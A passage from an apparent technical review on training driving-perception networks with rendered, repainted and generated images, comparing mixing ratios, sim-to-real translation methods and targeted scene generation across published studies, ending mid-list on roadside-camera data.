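| Cityscapes (real) | None | 85.0 | Not reported |

A network trained only on labels from GTA V scores 13.2 points lower than one trained on Cityscapes' own labels. Adding two more rendered datasets reduces the gap to 5.3 points without any photographs of the target streets. Self-training with GTA V alone reduces it by about as much. The best combination reduces it to 2.8 points.

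Part of that remainder may come from the labels. A network trained on other real datasets also falls 2 points short of one trained on Cityscapes. Englert and Dubbelman show that Cityscapes annotators outlined the separate bars of some fences but filled in others as one area, and that they missed some poles and signs. A network can therefore lose points on Cityscapes for a correct answer. These labelling differences are an example of the best joint error in the bound, and more realistic rendering would not remove them.

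Training on the three rendered sets without self-training also gave a higher score on Cityscapes than training on BDD100K's real labels, 79.7 against 77.7, but the rendered sets contain about 42,000 images and BDD100K has 7,000. Bai and colleagues' results suggest that a single rendered image is less useful for training than a photograph. They trained one network on GTA V and another on the 2,975 training photographs of Cityscapes, then tested both on BDD100K and Mapillary. The GTA V network scored 62.5 and 72.0, and the Cityscapes network scored 67.6 and 78.5 with less than an eighth as many training images.

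The choice of rendered images matters too. When Englert and colleagues replaced UrbanSyn with Synscapes, the score for training without photographs fell from 79.7 to 75.9, even though Synscapes has more than three times as many images and imitates the content of Cityscapes. With self-training on Cityscapes photographs, the same change lowered the score by only 0.7 points. Self-training protects against a poor choice of renders, but more photographs do not necessarily help further. With GTA V labels, adding unlabelled images from the Cityscapes recordings changed the score from 79.8 to 79.5.

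These scores are all for segmentation with a large network. Pretraining also helps less with conditions that are rare in general image collections, which Wei and colleagues say include rain, fog, night and snow.

### Rendered images first, real ones afterwards

A developer who can label a few photographs can train on rendered images first and then on those photographs. Englert and colleagues did this with the three rendered sets and 186 labelled Cityscapes photographs, one sixteenth of the training set, and their network scored 83.0. When they also used the unlabelled Cityscapes photographs in both stages, the score rose to 85.1, the same as they got by training on the rendered sets and then on all 2,975 labelled photographs.

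At an hour and a half per image, labelling 186 photographs takes about 280 hours, compared with about 4,460 for the full set. Most of that saving does not come from the rendered images. The same network scored 83.5 without them, using the 186 labels and the unlabelled photographs, so the rendered images added 1.6 points. With all the real labels, they added only 0.1, from 85.0 to 85.1. Wrenninge and Unger's older network had gained up to 2.3 points from training on rendered images first, even when it was then trained on all of Cityscapes. A pretrained backbone now provides some of the benefit that used to come from rendered images.

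The order of training can also matter. *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (Bay, von Marcard and Fazlija, 2025) compared two ways of training a detector of warehouse pallets, either on renders and then photographs or on a mix of the two. The study used 160 training photographs and three sets of 500 renders, and ran each experiment ten times. Training on the renders first usually gave better results than mixing the same images, especially when there were few photographs. This is probably because the last stage fits the network to real images only, while mixed training keeps fitting it to renders too.

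The differences were modest and sometimes within the variation between runs, and each test set had only 20 photographs. Renders alone did not replace the photographs. On pallets like those in the training photographs, the best detector trained only on renders was only slightly better than one trained on 16 photographs. Partly realistic scenes worked best for these familiar pallets, while heavily randomized scenes worked best for pallets in unusual colours and positions.

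### Mixing rendered and real images

Mixing rendered and real images is the older practice. In *Playing for Data* (2016), Richter and colleagues trained networks on their game images and CamVid, a small set of labelled street video. A network trained on the game images and a third of CamVid's training set did better than one trained on all of CamVid alone. Labelled street images were much scarcer then, and backbone networks were weaker.

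Özeren and Bhowmick (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Tasks*, tested mixing real photographs with rendered images to train detectors of cars and pedestrians. To 6,000 photographs from KITTI, they added 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 rendered images made by their own company. Detection on KITTI improved with each increase, and the one-to-one mix was best. They tried no larger share of rendered images, so a larger one might work better still. A one-to-one mix of rendered images and BDD100K photographs also did better than those photographs alone.

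The renders also helped on streets outside the training data. Adding them to KITTI improved detection on BDD100K, and adding them to BDD100K improved detection on KITTI. A detector trained only on renders did poorly on KITTI. Özeren and Bhowmick started every network from random weights, so unlike the segmentation networks above, this detector had not been trained on any photographs.

Adding rendered laser scans to real ones, by contrast, lowered the detector's score on new scans from the same real dataset. Yet a detector trained on A2D2, a German dataset, did better on KITTI when its training set included rendered scans. Özeren and Bhowmick suggest that each dataset has its own pattern of laser points and that rendered scans make the detector fit that pattern less closely, which lowers its score on scans that share the pattern but can raise it on scans that don't.

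In *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes*, Zhu, Lin and Wu (2026) studied a setting that the usual datasets hardly cover. They filmed country roads, market towns and villages in Henan province with a phone on the dashboard, and built similar scenes in Unreal Engine. Their 14 classes include electric tricycles, roadside stalls and slow four-wheeled vehicles for older people. They trained 13 detectors on 4,200 photographs, either alone or with 2,100 or 4,200 rendered images added, setting aside 30% of each set for validation. They then tested the detectors on 517 other photographs. The table gives mAP at an overlap of 0.5 for the larger detectors, with an average calculated from the results for all 13.

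| Detector | No renders | 2,100 renders | 4,200 renders |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 73.3 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| YOLOv8m | 71.4 | 73.6 | 69.9 |
| YOLO26m | 70.7 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| YOLOv5mu | 74.7 | 74.3 | 70.4 |
| RT-DETR-L | 73.6 | 69.2 | 69.1 |
| Average of all 13 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 66.9 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that one rendered image to two real ones is the best ratio, but only five of the 13 detectors improved with this mix, while one stayed the same and seven got worse. The mix did produce the highest single score, 1.1 points above the best detector trained only on photographs. The evidence that too many renders do harm is stronger, since 12 of the 13 detectors scored lower with the one-to-one mix than with photographs alone.

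The rendered labels may be part of the problem. Zhu and colleagues rendered an image in which each class had one colour, then drew a box around every connected patch of that colour, rather than taking the boxes from the 3D scene. Two scooters parked against each other would get a single box, and a tree behind a pole could get two. Giving each object its own colour, as in Virtual KITTI, would avoid both errors. Better labels might therefore allow a larger share of rendered images in the training set.

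### Why the best ratio does not carry over

The best ratio of rendered to real images differs widely between published studies, even for similar scenes. Benkedadra and colleagues got their best results on construction sites with one rendered image for every nine real ones. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jaemin Kim, Ingook Wang and Jungho Yu, also on construction sites, in which the best mix was four rendered images for every real one.

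One reason is that "ratio" can describe two different experiments. Benkedadra and colleagues replaced photographs with renders, so at one to one their detector trained on half as many photographs, and its score fell from 55.0 to 33.5. At the same ratio, Özeren and Bhowmick kept all their photographs and added renders, which doubled the training set from 6,000 images to 12,000. This also doubled the number of training steps in 50 passes, though they report that all the networks had stopped improving by then.

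The training photographs matter as much as the renders. A detector improves a lot with the first few hundred photographs and less with later ones. Their value also depends on how closely they resemble the test images. Zhu and colleagues took their 4,720 photographs from 145 minutes of video, about one every two seconds, and drew the test photographs from the same collection, so some test images probably show nearly the same view as a training image. Renders can add little in that test, but they might add more on roads in another province.

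The result also depends on the detector and its earlier training. With the same 2,100 renders, YOLO11m gained 2.5 points and RT-DETR-L lost 4.4. Zhu and colleagues suspect that RT-DETR-L did worse because its attention covers the whole image and so depends more on overall texture and lighting, but they did not test this. All their detectors were pretrained on COCO, a large set of labelled everyday photographs. Özeren and Bhowmick trained theirs from scratch, and a detector trained that way can learn basic shapes from almost any labelled image.

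Ben-David and colleagues also proved a bound for training on a mix of source and real images. Extra source images reduce the error from learning on a small sample, but the more weight they have in training, the more error they add through the divergence and the best joint error. The best weight therefore depends on how many real labels there are and how much the two domains differ, and with enough real labels it can be zero. A developer has to find it by training the intended detector on several mixes and testing each version on photographs from drives left out of the training set.

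## Does repainting rendered images close the gap?

A repainted image keeps the graphics engine's layout and labels but gets its appearance from a generative model. Repainting is difficult because the model has to change almost every pixel while leaving each labelled object in place.

### Translation without matching pairs

A repainting network would be easiest to train on pairs, each a render and a photograph of the same scene, but such pairs hardly exist. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which needs only a collection of renders and a separate collection of photographs. A network G repaints the renders, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the results from photographs, as in any GAN.

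The discriminator checks only whether the output looks like a photograph of some street. G could turn a render of a crossroads into a convincing motorway and still pass. CycleGAN therefore trains another network, F, to turn photographs into renders, and penalises any difference after a round trip:

L_cyc = average of ‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + average of ‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁.

Here x is a render, y is a photograph, and the bars stand for the sum of absolute differences between pixel values. The full training error is the GAN error in each direction plus 10 times L_cyc.

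A successful round trip doesn't guarantee that the labels still fit. If G paints every tree as a building and F paints every building as a tree, the render comes back unchanged. *CyCADA* (Hoffman, Tzeng and colleagues, 2017) reports that some photographed house numbers turned into a different handwritten digit when translated, yet still came back correctly. The team therefore trained a classifier on the labelled source images, froze it, and penalised G whenever the classifier's answer changed after translation.

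On street scenes, the full method raised the share of correctly classified pixels from 54% to 82%, compared with 93% for a network trained on real images. Roads and buildings make up most of the pixels, so this figure depends little on how well the network classifies pedestrians.

### Trees in the sky

These methods still painted objects that were not in the render. In *Enhancing photorealism enhancement*, Richter, Abu AlHaija and Koltun (2021) proposed that this happens because the rendered and real images differ in content. Images from Grand Theft Auto V usually have sky at the top, where Cityscapes photographs often have trees. A discriminator can recognise a photograph by those trees, so the generator learns to paint leaves in the sky. Some networks also added a star-shaped logo at the bottom of the picture, because the car that recorded Cityscapes has one on its hood.

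To prevent this, Richter and colleagues showed the discriminator small crops, about 7% of the image instead of the usual 30 to 50%. They also matched the crops by their features, so that the discriminator compared sky with sky and road with road. The repainting network received the game's G-buffer, which records the depth, surface direction and material at each pixel. An error term penalised large changes in structure. Crowd workers judged the results more realistic than those of every earlier method compared. However, the network covered the game's parched hills with greenery to match the German landscape. Cityscapes has separate classes for vegetation and open ground, so some of the original labels may no longer fit.

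Pasios and Nikolaidis (2024), in *CARLA2Real*, adapted this method to the CARLA simulator and tested the repainted images as training data. A segmentation network trained on raw renders of one CARLA town had an mIoU of 6.5 on Cityscapes, and one trained on repainted versions had 16.7. For a second town, the score rose from 7.2 to 19.7. The same network reached 41.4 when trained on Cityscapes. Most of the improvement came from large surfaces. In the first town, the score for road rose from 12.5 to 70.0, while the score for traffic signs rose only from 0.8 to 3.3.

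Another of their tests separates the effect of appearance from that of label errors. The network trained on raw renders of the first town scored 55.5 on other raw renders but 19.4 on repainted ones, while a network trained on repainted images scored 54.4 on repainted images. If repainting had moved or erased many objects at random, the last score should have been much lower. The labels therefore still seem to match the repainted images fairly well, and the change in appearance accounts for most of the drop from 55.5 to 19.4.

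Older translation methods were less reliable. Pasios and Nikolaidis cite a 2022 comparison on the Grand Theft Auto images in which gains were small and some methods lowered accuracy, mainly because the labels no longer matched the images.

### Loose and tight guidance

Newer methods use diffusion models pretrained on large amounts of real video, so the models have learned how streets look before they are adapted to a simulator. The graphics engine supplies the conditioning input, and the choice of input determines what the model can change.

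| Guidance | What it fixes | What it leaves open or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Class image | The area each class covers | Shape and detail within a class |
| Edges | Outlines | Colour and material; a shadow's outline can become an object |
| Depth | Distances and large surfaces | Colours and road markings |
| Base colour (surface colour without light) | Colours and markings | Shape, where neighbouring surfaces have similar colours |
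| Blurred original video | Light and overall look | Little, so the result can still look rendered |

The model can move, replace or erase a labelled object if guidance is too loose, while tight guidance preserves the simulator's look along with its layout. Chang and Santhosh report in *Cosmos Transfer 2.5 Control Modalities* that putting too much weight on the blurred video in NVIDIA's model returns the original, and putting too much on the class image can produce unrealistic objects.

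The weights also affect each other, because the program scales them down if they add up to more than 1. Suppose a developer gives classes and edges a weight of 0.5 each, then raises the class weight to 1.5 to get a bigger change. The program now uses 0.75 for classes and 0.25 for edges, which halves the influence of the edges.

Ji and Jin are more optimistic about labels in an NVIDIA tutorial, *Cosmos Transfer 2.5 Sim2Real for Simulator Videos*. They made 18 versions of one simulated scene, in which a car drives the wrong way across a junction, varying the light, weather and road surface. They state that the simulator's boxes and class labels remain accurate in all 18. However, they used only one scene and report no test of a network trained on the results. In one caption, they ask for snow that partly hides the yellow grid painted on the junction, so a label for that grid would no longer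 match the picture.

### The same CARLA scenes, raw and repainted

The model in *NeuralSRender* receives five images from the G-buffer for every frame: base colour, depth, surface direction, and how metallic and how rough each surface is. A caption sets the weather and time of day. The model does not receive the finished render, so it cannot copy the simulator's lighting.

Simulated video comes with an exact G-buffer but looks artificial, while real video needs another network to estimate its G-buffer, and that network makes mistakes. The researchers therefore trained the model in two stages. They first taught it to follow the G-buffer on 1,795 simulated clips, then froze the part that reads the G-buffer and adapted the model's style on 5,819 real clips. When they left that part trainable, errors in the estimated G-buffers degraded some of what it had learned about light and shadow.

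Mixing both kinds of video in a single stage also caused errors, such as painting the rear of a car as its front. The car's 2D box would still fit, but its heading label would be wrong by 180 degrees.

The fully repainted images raised detection on real photographs by 5.5 points at an overlap threshold of 0.5. The table includes AP, a stricter score that averages over higher overlap thresholds as well. The last column shows how far the repainted video's depth, as estimated by another network, differs from that of the original.

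| Guidance | Detection (AP) | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| None (original renders) | 16.7 | None |
| Depth only | 14.7 | 0.060 |
| Edges only | 17.1 | 0.040 |
| Base colour only | 18.8 | 0.041 |
| All five images | 19.4 | 0.032 |

Guidance by depth alone preserved depth worst. The researchers explain that it is hard to represent both near and distant parts of an outdoor scene in a single depth image. If 256 shades of grey cover 200 metres, for example, each shade spans about 0.8 metres, so a pedestrian half a metre in front of a hedge can have the same shade as the hedge. The model may then paint hedge where the label marks a person.

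This would explain why depth guidance harmed detection even though it improved segmentation. For detection, the guidance has to separate every labelled object from its background. Edges do this, but they come from the finished render and can include shadows. Base colour separates a red car from a grey road but not a grey curb from the same road. The full set of guidance images works better because one image often shows a boundary that another misses.

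The improvement is modest, but the test is fair because the raw and repainted images had the same scenes and labels, and the real clips used to adapt the model came from a different dataset than the test photographs. Repainting also takes little computing time. One large graphics processor can repaint about 0.6 frames per second, or 25,000 frames in roughly 12 hours.

### A reference image can disturb the layout

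Zhao and colleagues' method, DriveCtrl, also uses depth as guidance, along with a caption and one real photograph that sets the style. They repainted 2,400 frames from the SHIFT dataset in the style of Cityscapes, trained a segmentation network on them and tested it on real Cityscapes images. Its mIoU was 45.5, compared with 34.4 for one trained on the raw renders. Segmentation also improved in the depth-only result above. Zhao and colleagues did not test object detection, the task on which depth guidance failed.

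They ran the same test with four other generators.

| Training images | mIoU on Cityscapes |
|---|---|
| Raw renders | 34.4 |
| Wan, the video model on which DriveCtrl builds | 10.6 |
| AnimateDiff | 22.7 |
| ControlVideo | 25.8 |
| CARLA2Real | 35.3 |
| DriveCtrl | 45.5 |

Three of the five generators produced images that were worse for training than the original renders, for different reasons. ControlVideo distorted the scene. AnimateDiff kept the layout fairly well but produced poor colours and unrealistic materials.

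Wan treats the style photograph as the first frame of the video, so parts of its street can appear in the repainted scene. To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues paired every training clip with a randomly chosen photograph, so that the photograph's layout no longer helped predict the clip and the model had to take the layout from the depth images. Without random pairing, their adapted model scored only 20.3. Adapting the model took just ten short daytime clips per style, but Zhao and colleagues have not tried night or bad weather.

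### A simulated copy of two Korean districts

Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, made matching pairs of rendered and real images, which CycleGAN does not need. They used a digital twin, a simulated copy of the roads, buildings and terrain in two urban districts in South Korea. Their program uses satellite navigation data from a recorded drive to locate the drive in the copy. It replaces each labelled car, bus and truck with the most similar 3D model, and works out where the sensors sat on the recording car. The render shows nearly the same view as the photograph, although the corners of the vehicles' bounding boxes are off by 0.57 metres on average.

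A diffusion model then learned to turn these renders into the matching photographs, guided by the render, a depth image and a class image, each with its own ControlNet. Lim and colleagues also tried two other ways of using the render. SDEdit, which starts from a half-noisy copy of the render instead of pure noise, kept the road layout but also the simulator's look. Its FID was 57.2, against 13.5 for the ControlNet version. Smaller adapter networks reached an FID of 22.1 but lost thin structures such as lane markings.

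They trained a camera-only 3D detector on each kind of image and tested it on real recordings from these districts and other places.

| Training images | mAP |
|---|---|
| Raw renders | 6.86 |
| Repainted renders | 33.94 |
| Photographs | 37.59 |
| Photographs and repainted renders | 38.60 |

Repainting raised the score almost fivefold, to 90% of the score with photographs. Adding the repainted images to the photographs gained one more point. That gain might be due to chance, but not to longer training, because the team halved the number of passes through the combined set.

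The 90% does not mean that a developer could skip the photographs, because Lim and colleagues trained the repainting model on the same 134 recordings whose repainted copies then trained the detector. The model had already been trained to reproduce the photograph for every render it repainted, so its output may partly consist of memorized photographs. The vehicles' positions also came from the recordings' labels. The test recordings were separate, but about a third came from the same two districts, so some may show streets the repainting model had trained on.

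A harder test used 241 new simulated drives through the two districts, with no matching recordings. The table gives mAP for two other detectors on real recordings from those districts.

| Training images | Frames | DETR3D | PETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from the two districts | 24,000 | 48.8 | 55.2 |
| Photographs from other places | 47,000 | 40.0 | 50.6 |
| Repainted new drives | 28,000 | 29.4 | 34.4 |
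| Repainted new drives and repainted recordings | 52,000 | 45.5 | 49.1 |
| All repainted images and photographs from other places | 99,000 | 51.0 | 55.8 |

A detector trained only on the new drives reached about 60% of the score of one trained on local photographs, and did worse than one trained on photographs from other places. This is a better estimate of what repainting can do for scenes that nobody has recorded, although the repainting model had trained on photographs of the same districts. The best mix slightly outperformed local photographs alone, but it contained four times as many frames. Lim and colleagues do not compare the detector trained on this mix with one trained on all their photographs, about 71,000 frames.

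Repainting the Korean renders produced a much larger gain than in *NeuralSRender*, where detection at the 0.5 threshold improved by about a sixth. The tasks and simulators differ, and the raw Korean renders were a very weak starting point. The Korean repainting model was also trained on images from the same cameras and many of the same streets as the test. A developer repainting simulator images for a city without recordings should probably expect a gain closer to the one in *NeuralSRender*.

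### TIER IV's pipeline

Companies have also started to use this combination. Tsutake (2026), in *Synthetic camera data generation for autonomous driving detection models*, describes a pipeline at TIER IV, which works on the open-source driving software Autoware. A simulator supplies the rendered video, object masks and edge images. A vision-language model, Cosmos Reason, writes the captions, and Cosmos Transfer repaints the video.

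TIER IV found the results "applicable for training" detectors and prefers this approach to simulating the camera's physics in detail. Tsutake's summary gives no scores, so it doesn't show how much the images help. S&P Global's *Tier IV accelerates autonomous driving collaboration with Nvidia using Alpamayo and Cosmos* reports that TIER IV is also adding Cosmos to its shared data platform to cover rare situations.

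### Repainting or a better backbone

All these training tests used fairly small or older perception networks. The segmentation network trained on fully repainted CARLA images scored 40.8 on Cityscapes, while Englert and colleagues' network, which has a large DINOv2 backbone, scored 71.8 after training on raw game images. The two experiments used different renders, so the scores are not directly comparable, but a pretrained backbone clearly removes much of the appearance gap without repainting the images.

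Repainting may therefore add less to such a network. Self-training can use the same unlabelled photographs of real streets as repainting, and it raised the DINOv2 network's score by 8 points without any risk of erasing a labelled pedestrian from a rendered image. None of the repainting studies tested a backbone of this kind, so it is unknown whether combining the two methods would work better than self-training alone.

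Neither a better backbone nor repainting closes the content gap. If pedestrians never step out between parked cars in the simulator, they won't in the repainted images, unless the repainting model adds a pedestrian, who will then have no label.

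## Do generated images teach a network anything new?

A generative model can draw any number of streets, but it learned what streets look like from a limited set of photographs. One objection to adding its images to that same dataset is that they can't contain anything about the world that the photographs lack. Training on the photographs for longer might work just as well.

### What the objection proves

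The objection rests on a theorem called the data processing inequality, which Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply to training. Let X be the facts a network should learn, such as what cyclists look like in the rain. D is the training data and Z the trained network. If training uses nothing about X except D, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D).

I(X; Z) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about X. The proof writes the information in D and Z together in two ways:

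I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z).

The second term on the left is zero, because Z contains nothing about X beyond what is in D. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(X; Z) can't exceed I(X; D).

Suppose the delivery robots in a city carry either red or yellow flags, and no photograph in the dataset shows the flags. The dataset would be the same whichever colour they were, so no program that uses only the dataset can find out the colour. A generator could draw a robot with a red flag, but the colour would be a guess.

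The inequality has a different form when the developer also uses an outside signal S, such as a second model trained on other data or a program that checks results:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D).

The added term is the information that the signal S provides about X beyond what is in the dataset. Without such a signal, a network trained repeatedly on its own output can at best keep the information it has. In practice, it loses some in each round, according to Li and colleagues.

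The theorem limits how much information is available but doesn't show how much of it a network uses. In one of the experiments below, a detector scored 36.1 mAP after normal training on 28,130 real frames and 42.2 after twice as many passes over the same frames. The extra passes added no information about streets. Generated images could likewise help a network learn more from what the dataset already contains.

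### A generator that sees only the training set

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with image classifiers in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*. They trained each generator from scratch, using only the classifier's training photographs. On microscope pictures of blood cells, adding four generated images for every real one raised accuracy from 97.83% to 98.56%, which removed about a third of the errors.

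This is consistent with the theorem. The generator probably helps in the same way as mirroring a photograph, which adds no new scene but stops a classifier from relying on which way an object faces. A diffusion model can vary many more properties than the direction an object faces.

The team also estimated how many generated images are worth as much as a given number of new photographs. For CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs in ten classes, they fitted

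n_gen / n_base = 0.88^(n_base / 5,000) × (2.53^(n_real / n_base) − 1).

Here n_base is the number of photographs at the start, n_real the number of photographs added, and n_gen the number of generated images with the same effect. Starting from 5,000 photographs, it takes about 6,700 generated images to match 5,000 added photographs, about 23,800 to match 10,000 and about 66,800 to match 15,000. Each further generated image therefore adds less than the last. The formula is only a rough fit. Starting from 25,000 photographs, it predicts that 20,200 generated images would match 25,000 added photographs, although Wang and colleagues report that matching real images always took a larger number of generated ones.

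Training a generator on outside data did not automatically make its images more useful. The team also used images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model trained on a huge internet collection. It took about 16,100 of these to match the first 5,000 photographs, more than twice as many as from the generator trained only on CIFAR-10. The larger model's training data covers more of the world, but its images probably look less like CIFAR-10's.

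A network trained to distinguish the closed generator's images from real ones did so with over 98% accuracy. Yet an ordinary classifier's features for the two kinds of image overlapped heavily. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports that networks also easily recognise images from the latest generators, even when people find them photorealistic. A network can still learn useful features from such images if it doesn't come to rely on the differences between them and real ones.

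### Where new information can enter

Most driving generators do use outside information. It can come from several places.

| Source | Example | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on other images | A video model trained on internet video | Surfaces, objects and weather that the driving dataset hardly shows |
| 3D asset libraries | A truck model placed in a recorded scene | Objects at new positions, distances and headings |
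| Other viewpoints | Cameras on poles at a junction | Parts of the scene that the recording car did not see |
| The detector's mistakes | Scores on labelled scenes outside the training set | Which objects and scenes need more examples |

A detector's mistakes show that it needs more bicycles in its training data, but they contain no information about what a bicycle looks like. Someone also has to label the photographs used to find those mistakes.

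### Regenerating recorded scenes

When researchers regenerate a whole dataset from its own bounding boxes and maps, the scene layouts stay the same, so any new information must come from the generator's pretraining.

Adding generated images to real ones tends to bring small gains. *DreamDrive* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025) generated versions of the nuScenes training scenes and trained a network to mark vehicles and roads on a map seen from above. For vehicles, the mIoU was 36.0 with real images, 32.6 with generated images alone and 37.2 with both. For roads, the scores were 71.7, 70.8 and 73.0. The generated images were therefore good substitutes for the real ones but added little to them.

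Even a small gain can come from the training schedule. In a 2026 ICLR paper, Zeng and colleagues note that earlier studies usually trained a detector on generated images first and then on real ones, which took twice as many epochs, or passes through the data, as they gave the real-only detector used for comparison. When Zeng's team doubled the real-only training too, the advantage disappeared. The table gives results on nuScenes for two of the earlier generators, Panacea and SubjectDrive, and for the team's own, Dream4Drive, all with doubled training.

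| Training data | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|
| Real frames only | 38.4 | 50.4 |
| Real frames and Panacea | 37.1 | 49.2 |
| Real frames and SubjectDrive | 38.1 | 50.2 |
| Real frames and 420 from Dream4Drive | 38.7 | 50.6 |

With normal training, real frames alone gave an mAP of 34.5. Doubling the training raised it by 3.9 points with no new images, which is more than enough to make a useless set of generated images look helpful.

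Regenerating a scene can also lose information. Zeng and colleagues regenerated the nuScenes validation scenes with Dream4Drive and tested a detector trained on real images, which scored 36.1 mAP on the real scenes and 24.4 on the regenerated ones. The detector therefore kept 68% of its mAP, while the team's reported figure of 82% of real performance is based on NDS.

### Inserting objects in new places

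Dream4Drive changes the layout of recorded scenes by adding objects in new places. The 3D models of these objects also come from nuScenes. A program cuts an object out of a photograph, a pretrained image model draws it from other sides, and another model turns the views into a 3D shape. The front of a truck may thus come from the dataset, while its unseen back comes from what the pretrained models learned from other data.

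A vision-language model picked out scenes with a clear straight path near the car and proposed a starting position. People checked seven of these scenes. Ten objects, one for each nuScenes class, then moved along the path in each scene, one per video. Six labelled frames from each video gave 7 × 10 × 6 = 420 frames, less than 2% of the 28,130 real ones. The process took under three hours, including about five minutes of human work.

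Generated images gave an advantage of only 0.3 mAP over doubled training on real frames alone, and Zeng and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds. When they replaced the seven scenes with two other random selections, at a higher image resolution, the scores differed by at most 0.2. This suggests that the result doesn't depend much on the choice of scenes. The 0.3-point advantage could still be due to chance, because this test doesn't show how much the real-only score varies.

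The gains were larger at 512 × 768 pixels. At this resolution, the team also tested a simpler method that pastes the rendered objects straight into the photographs. In the full method, the generator redraws the whole frame and adds the missing shadows and reflections. The table gives mAP.

| Training length | Real frames only | With pasted objects | With re-rendered objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.1 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
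| Double | 42.2 | 42.9 | 43.6 |
| Triple | 43.1 | 43.1 | 44.5 |

After normal training, pasting alone provided 4.0 of the 4.6 points gained, so most of the benefit came from the new content rather than from realism. After training three times as long, the pasted frames no longer raised mAP, while the re-rendered ones still added 1.4 points. The detector may have already learned from the photographs everything it could learn from the pasted frames, or it may have started to rely on the pasted objects' unnatural edges. The experiment can't separate these explanations. In either case, realism matters more for a well-trained detector than the results after normal training suggest.

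Pasting's one lasting advantage was a lower heading error. After triple training, the error averaged about 22 degrees with pasted objects, 23 with re-rendered ones and 26 with real frames. A pasted object's heading matches its label exactly, whereas the generator may change an object's shape slightly.

The gain after normal training is surprisingly large. Each class appeared as the inserted object in only 42 frames, yet average precision rose by 5.7 points for traffic cones and 5.0 for barriers. An unusually poor result from the run trained only on real data could explain part of the gain. The pattern after triple training is more plausible, because the gains are largest for rare, large vehicles. Buses gained 4.1 points, trailers 3.6 and construction vehicles 3.2, while bicycles and barriers lost more than a point each.

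The mAP after triple training fell from 44.5 with 7 inserted scenes to 44.1 with 14 and 43.6 with 35. Zeng and colleagues suspect that too many unusual scenes draw the detector away from typical traffic. Repainting the 420 frames as rain or night and adding the copies raised the score slightly, to 44.8.

The location of the objects also made a small difference. After normal training, distant objects gave an mAP of 40.5 and close ones 39.7, perhaps because a close object hides other vehicles. Here too, repeated runs are needed to confirm such small differences.

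### Generating what the detector gets wrong

DriveDreamer-RSI, the system with the GPT-6 agent and the refitted boxes, uses the detector's mistakes to decide what to add to the training set. In each round, Yao and colleagues tested the detector on the 150 nuScenes validation scenes and picked the 75 where it did worst. For each of these scenes, they listed up to four classes that the detector had trouble with and found 16 training clips with a similar layout and similar motion of the recording car. The agent then edited those clips. The validation images never entered the training set.

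| Training data | Generated frames per real frame | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames only | 0 | 39.82 | 48.56 |
| With the whole training set regenerated | 0.94 | 41.89 | 51.61 |
| With targeted scenes, round 1 | 0.17 | 44.17 | 53.98 |
| With targeted scenes, round 3 | 0.48 | 45.98 | 55.74 |

Targeted scenes improved detection three times as much as regenerated ones, with about half as many generated frames. Regenerated scenes hardly improved detection of motorcycles and construction vehicles and worsened it for bicycles, while targeted scenes improved it for all three. These classes have the fewest labels in the training set, and a regenerated scene contains no more of these objects than the original.

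These scores are probably too high, because the team used the same validation scenes to choose targets and to measure the result. For example, if the detector misses the barriers at one roadworks site, the agent adds barriers to training scenes with a similar layout. The detector may then improve more at that site than at others. The agent also received notes on which earlier edits had raised the validation score, and this tailors the data further to the validation scenes. nuScenes has another 150 scenes for testing, and a score on those would show how much of the gain carries over.

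The detectors also differed in how much training they received. Each trained for 24 epochs, but an epoch with more frames includes more updates. The detector in the last row received as many updates as it would in 35.5 epochs of real frames, and the one trained with the regenerated set received as many as in 46.6. The extra updates could account for all of the 2.1 points gained from regeneration, given how much doubled training helped in the Dream4Drive experiments.

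Extra updates can't easily explain why targeted scenes beat regenerated ones, since the regenerated set led to more updates and a lower score. In the first round, the targeted frames increased updates by only 17%, but mAP rose by 4.4 points. The later rounds are harder to judge because the formula Yao and colleagues give for their method passes the detector's weights from one round to the next. If training continued from those weights, the final detector had trained for much longer than the one trained only on real data.

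The study also does not report how well a detector trained on random edits performed, so some of the benefit may come from inserting many objects, whatever the detector's weaknesses. The agent inserted objects in 97% of the scenes with chosen targets and 34% with random ones. However, an agent that used advice from earlier rounds gained more between rounds one and three than one without it, 1.8 points against 0.9.

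Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training*, chose which situations to target without using the test set. They worked on planning rather than detection, and their extra scenes were Gaussian splatting reconstructions in which the car takes a different path. They set aside 20,000 of these scenes to find situations the planner handled badly, then picked similar scenes from the remaining pool.

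On a difficult benchmark, a planner trained on 85,000 real scenes scored 27.5. Adding 50,000 randomly chosen reconstructed scenes raised the score to 29.5, while adding 50,000 chosen based on the planner's mistakes raised it to 32.4, more than double the gain. However, most scenes in that benchmark are also reconstructions, so the test favours training on such images.

The differences were smaller on 12,146 real scenes. The planner scored 84.2 when trained only on real scenes, and 85.9 when either 100,000 selected scenes or 237,000 unselected ones were added. Selection reduced the number of additional training scenes by more than half but did not raise the final score.

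### Filming traffic from the roadside

Another camera's view of the same traffic provides information that the car's own recordings lack. In *Beyond Vehicle-Centric Data*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a method called AnyR2V to generate images from the viewpoint of passing cars, based on data from cameras and laser scanners on poles at a city junction.

1. A program combines the laser points from many moments into a model of the fixed surroundings and a separate model of each moving object. It colours the points from the roadside cameras.
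2. It picks a passing car and places seven virtual cameras just above its roof. For each moment, it moves the other objects to their recorded positions and renders the coloured points, their depth and the labelled boxes.
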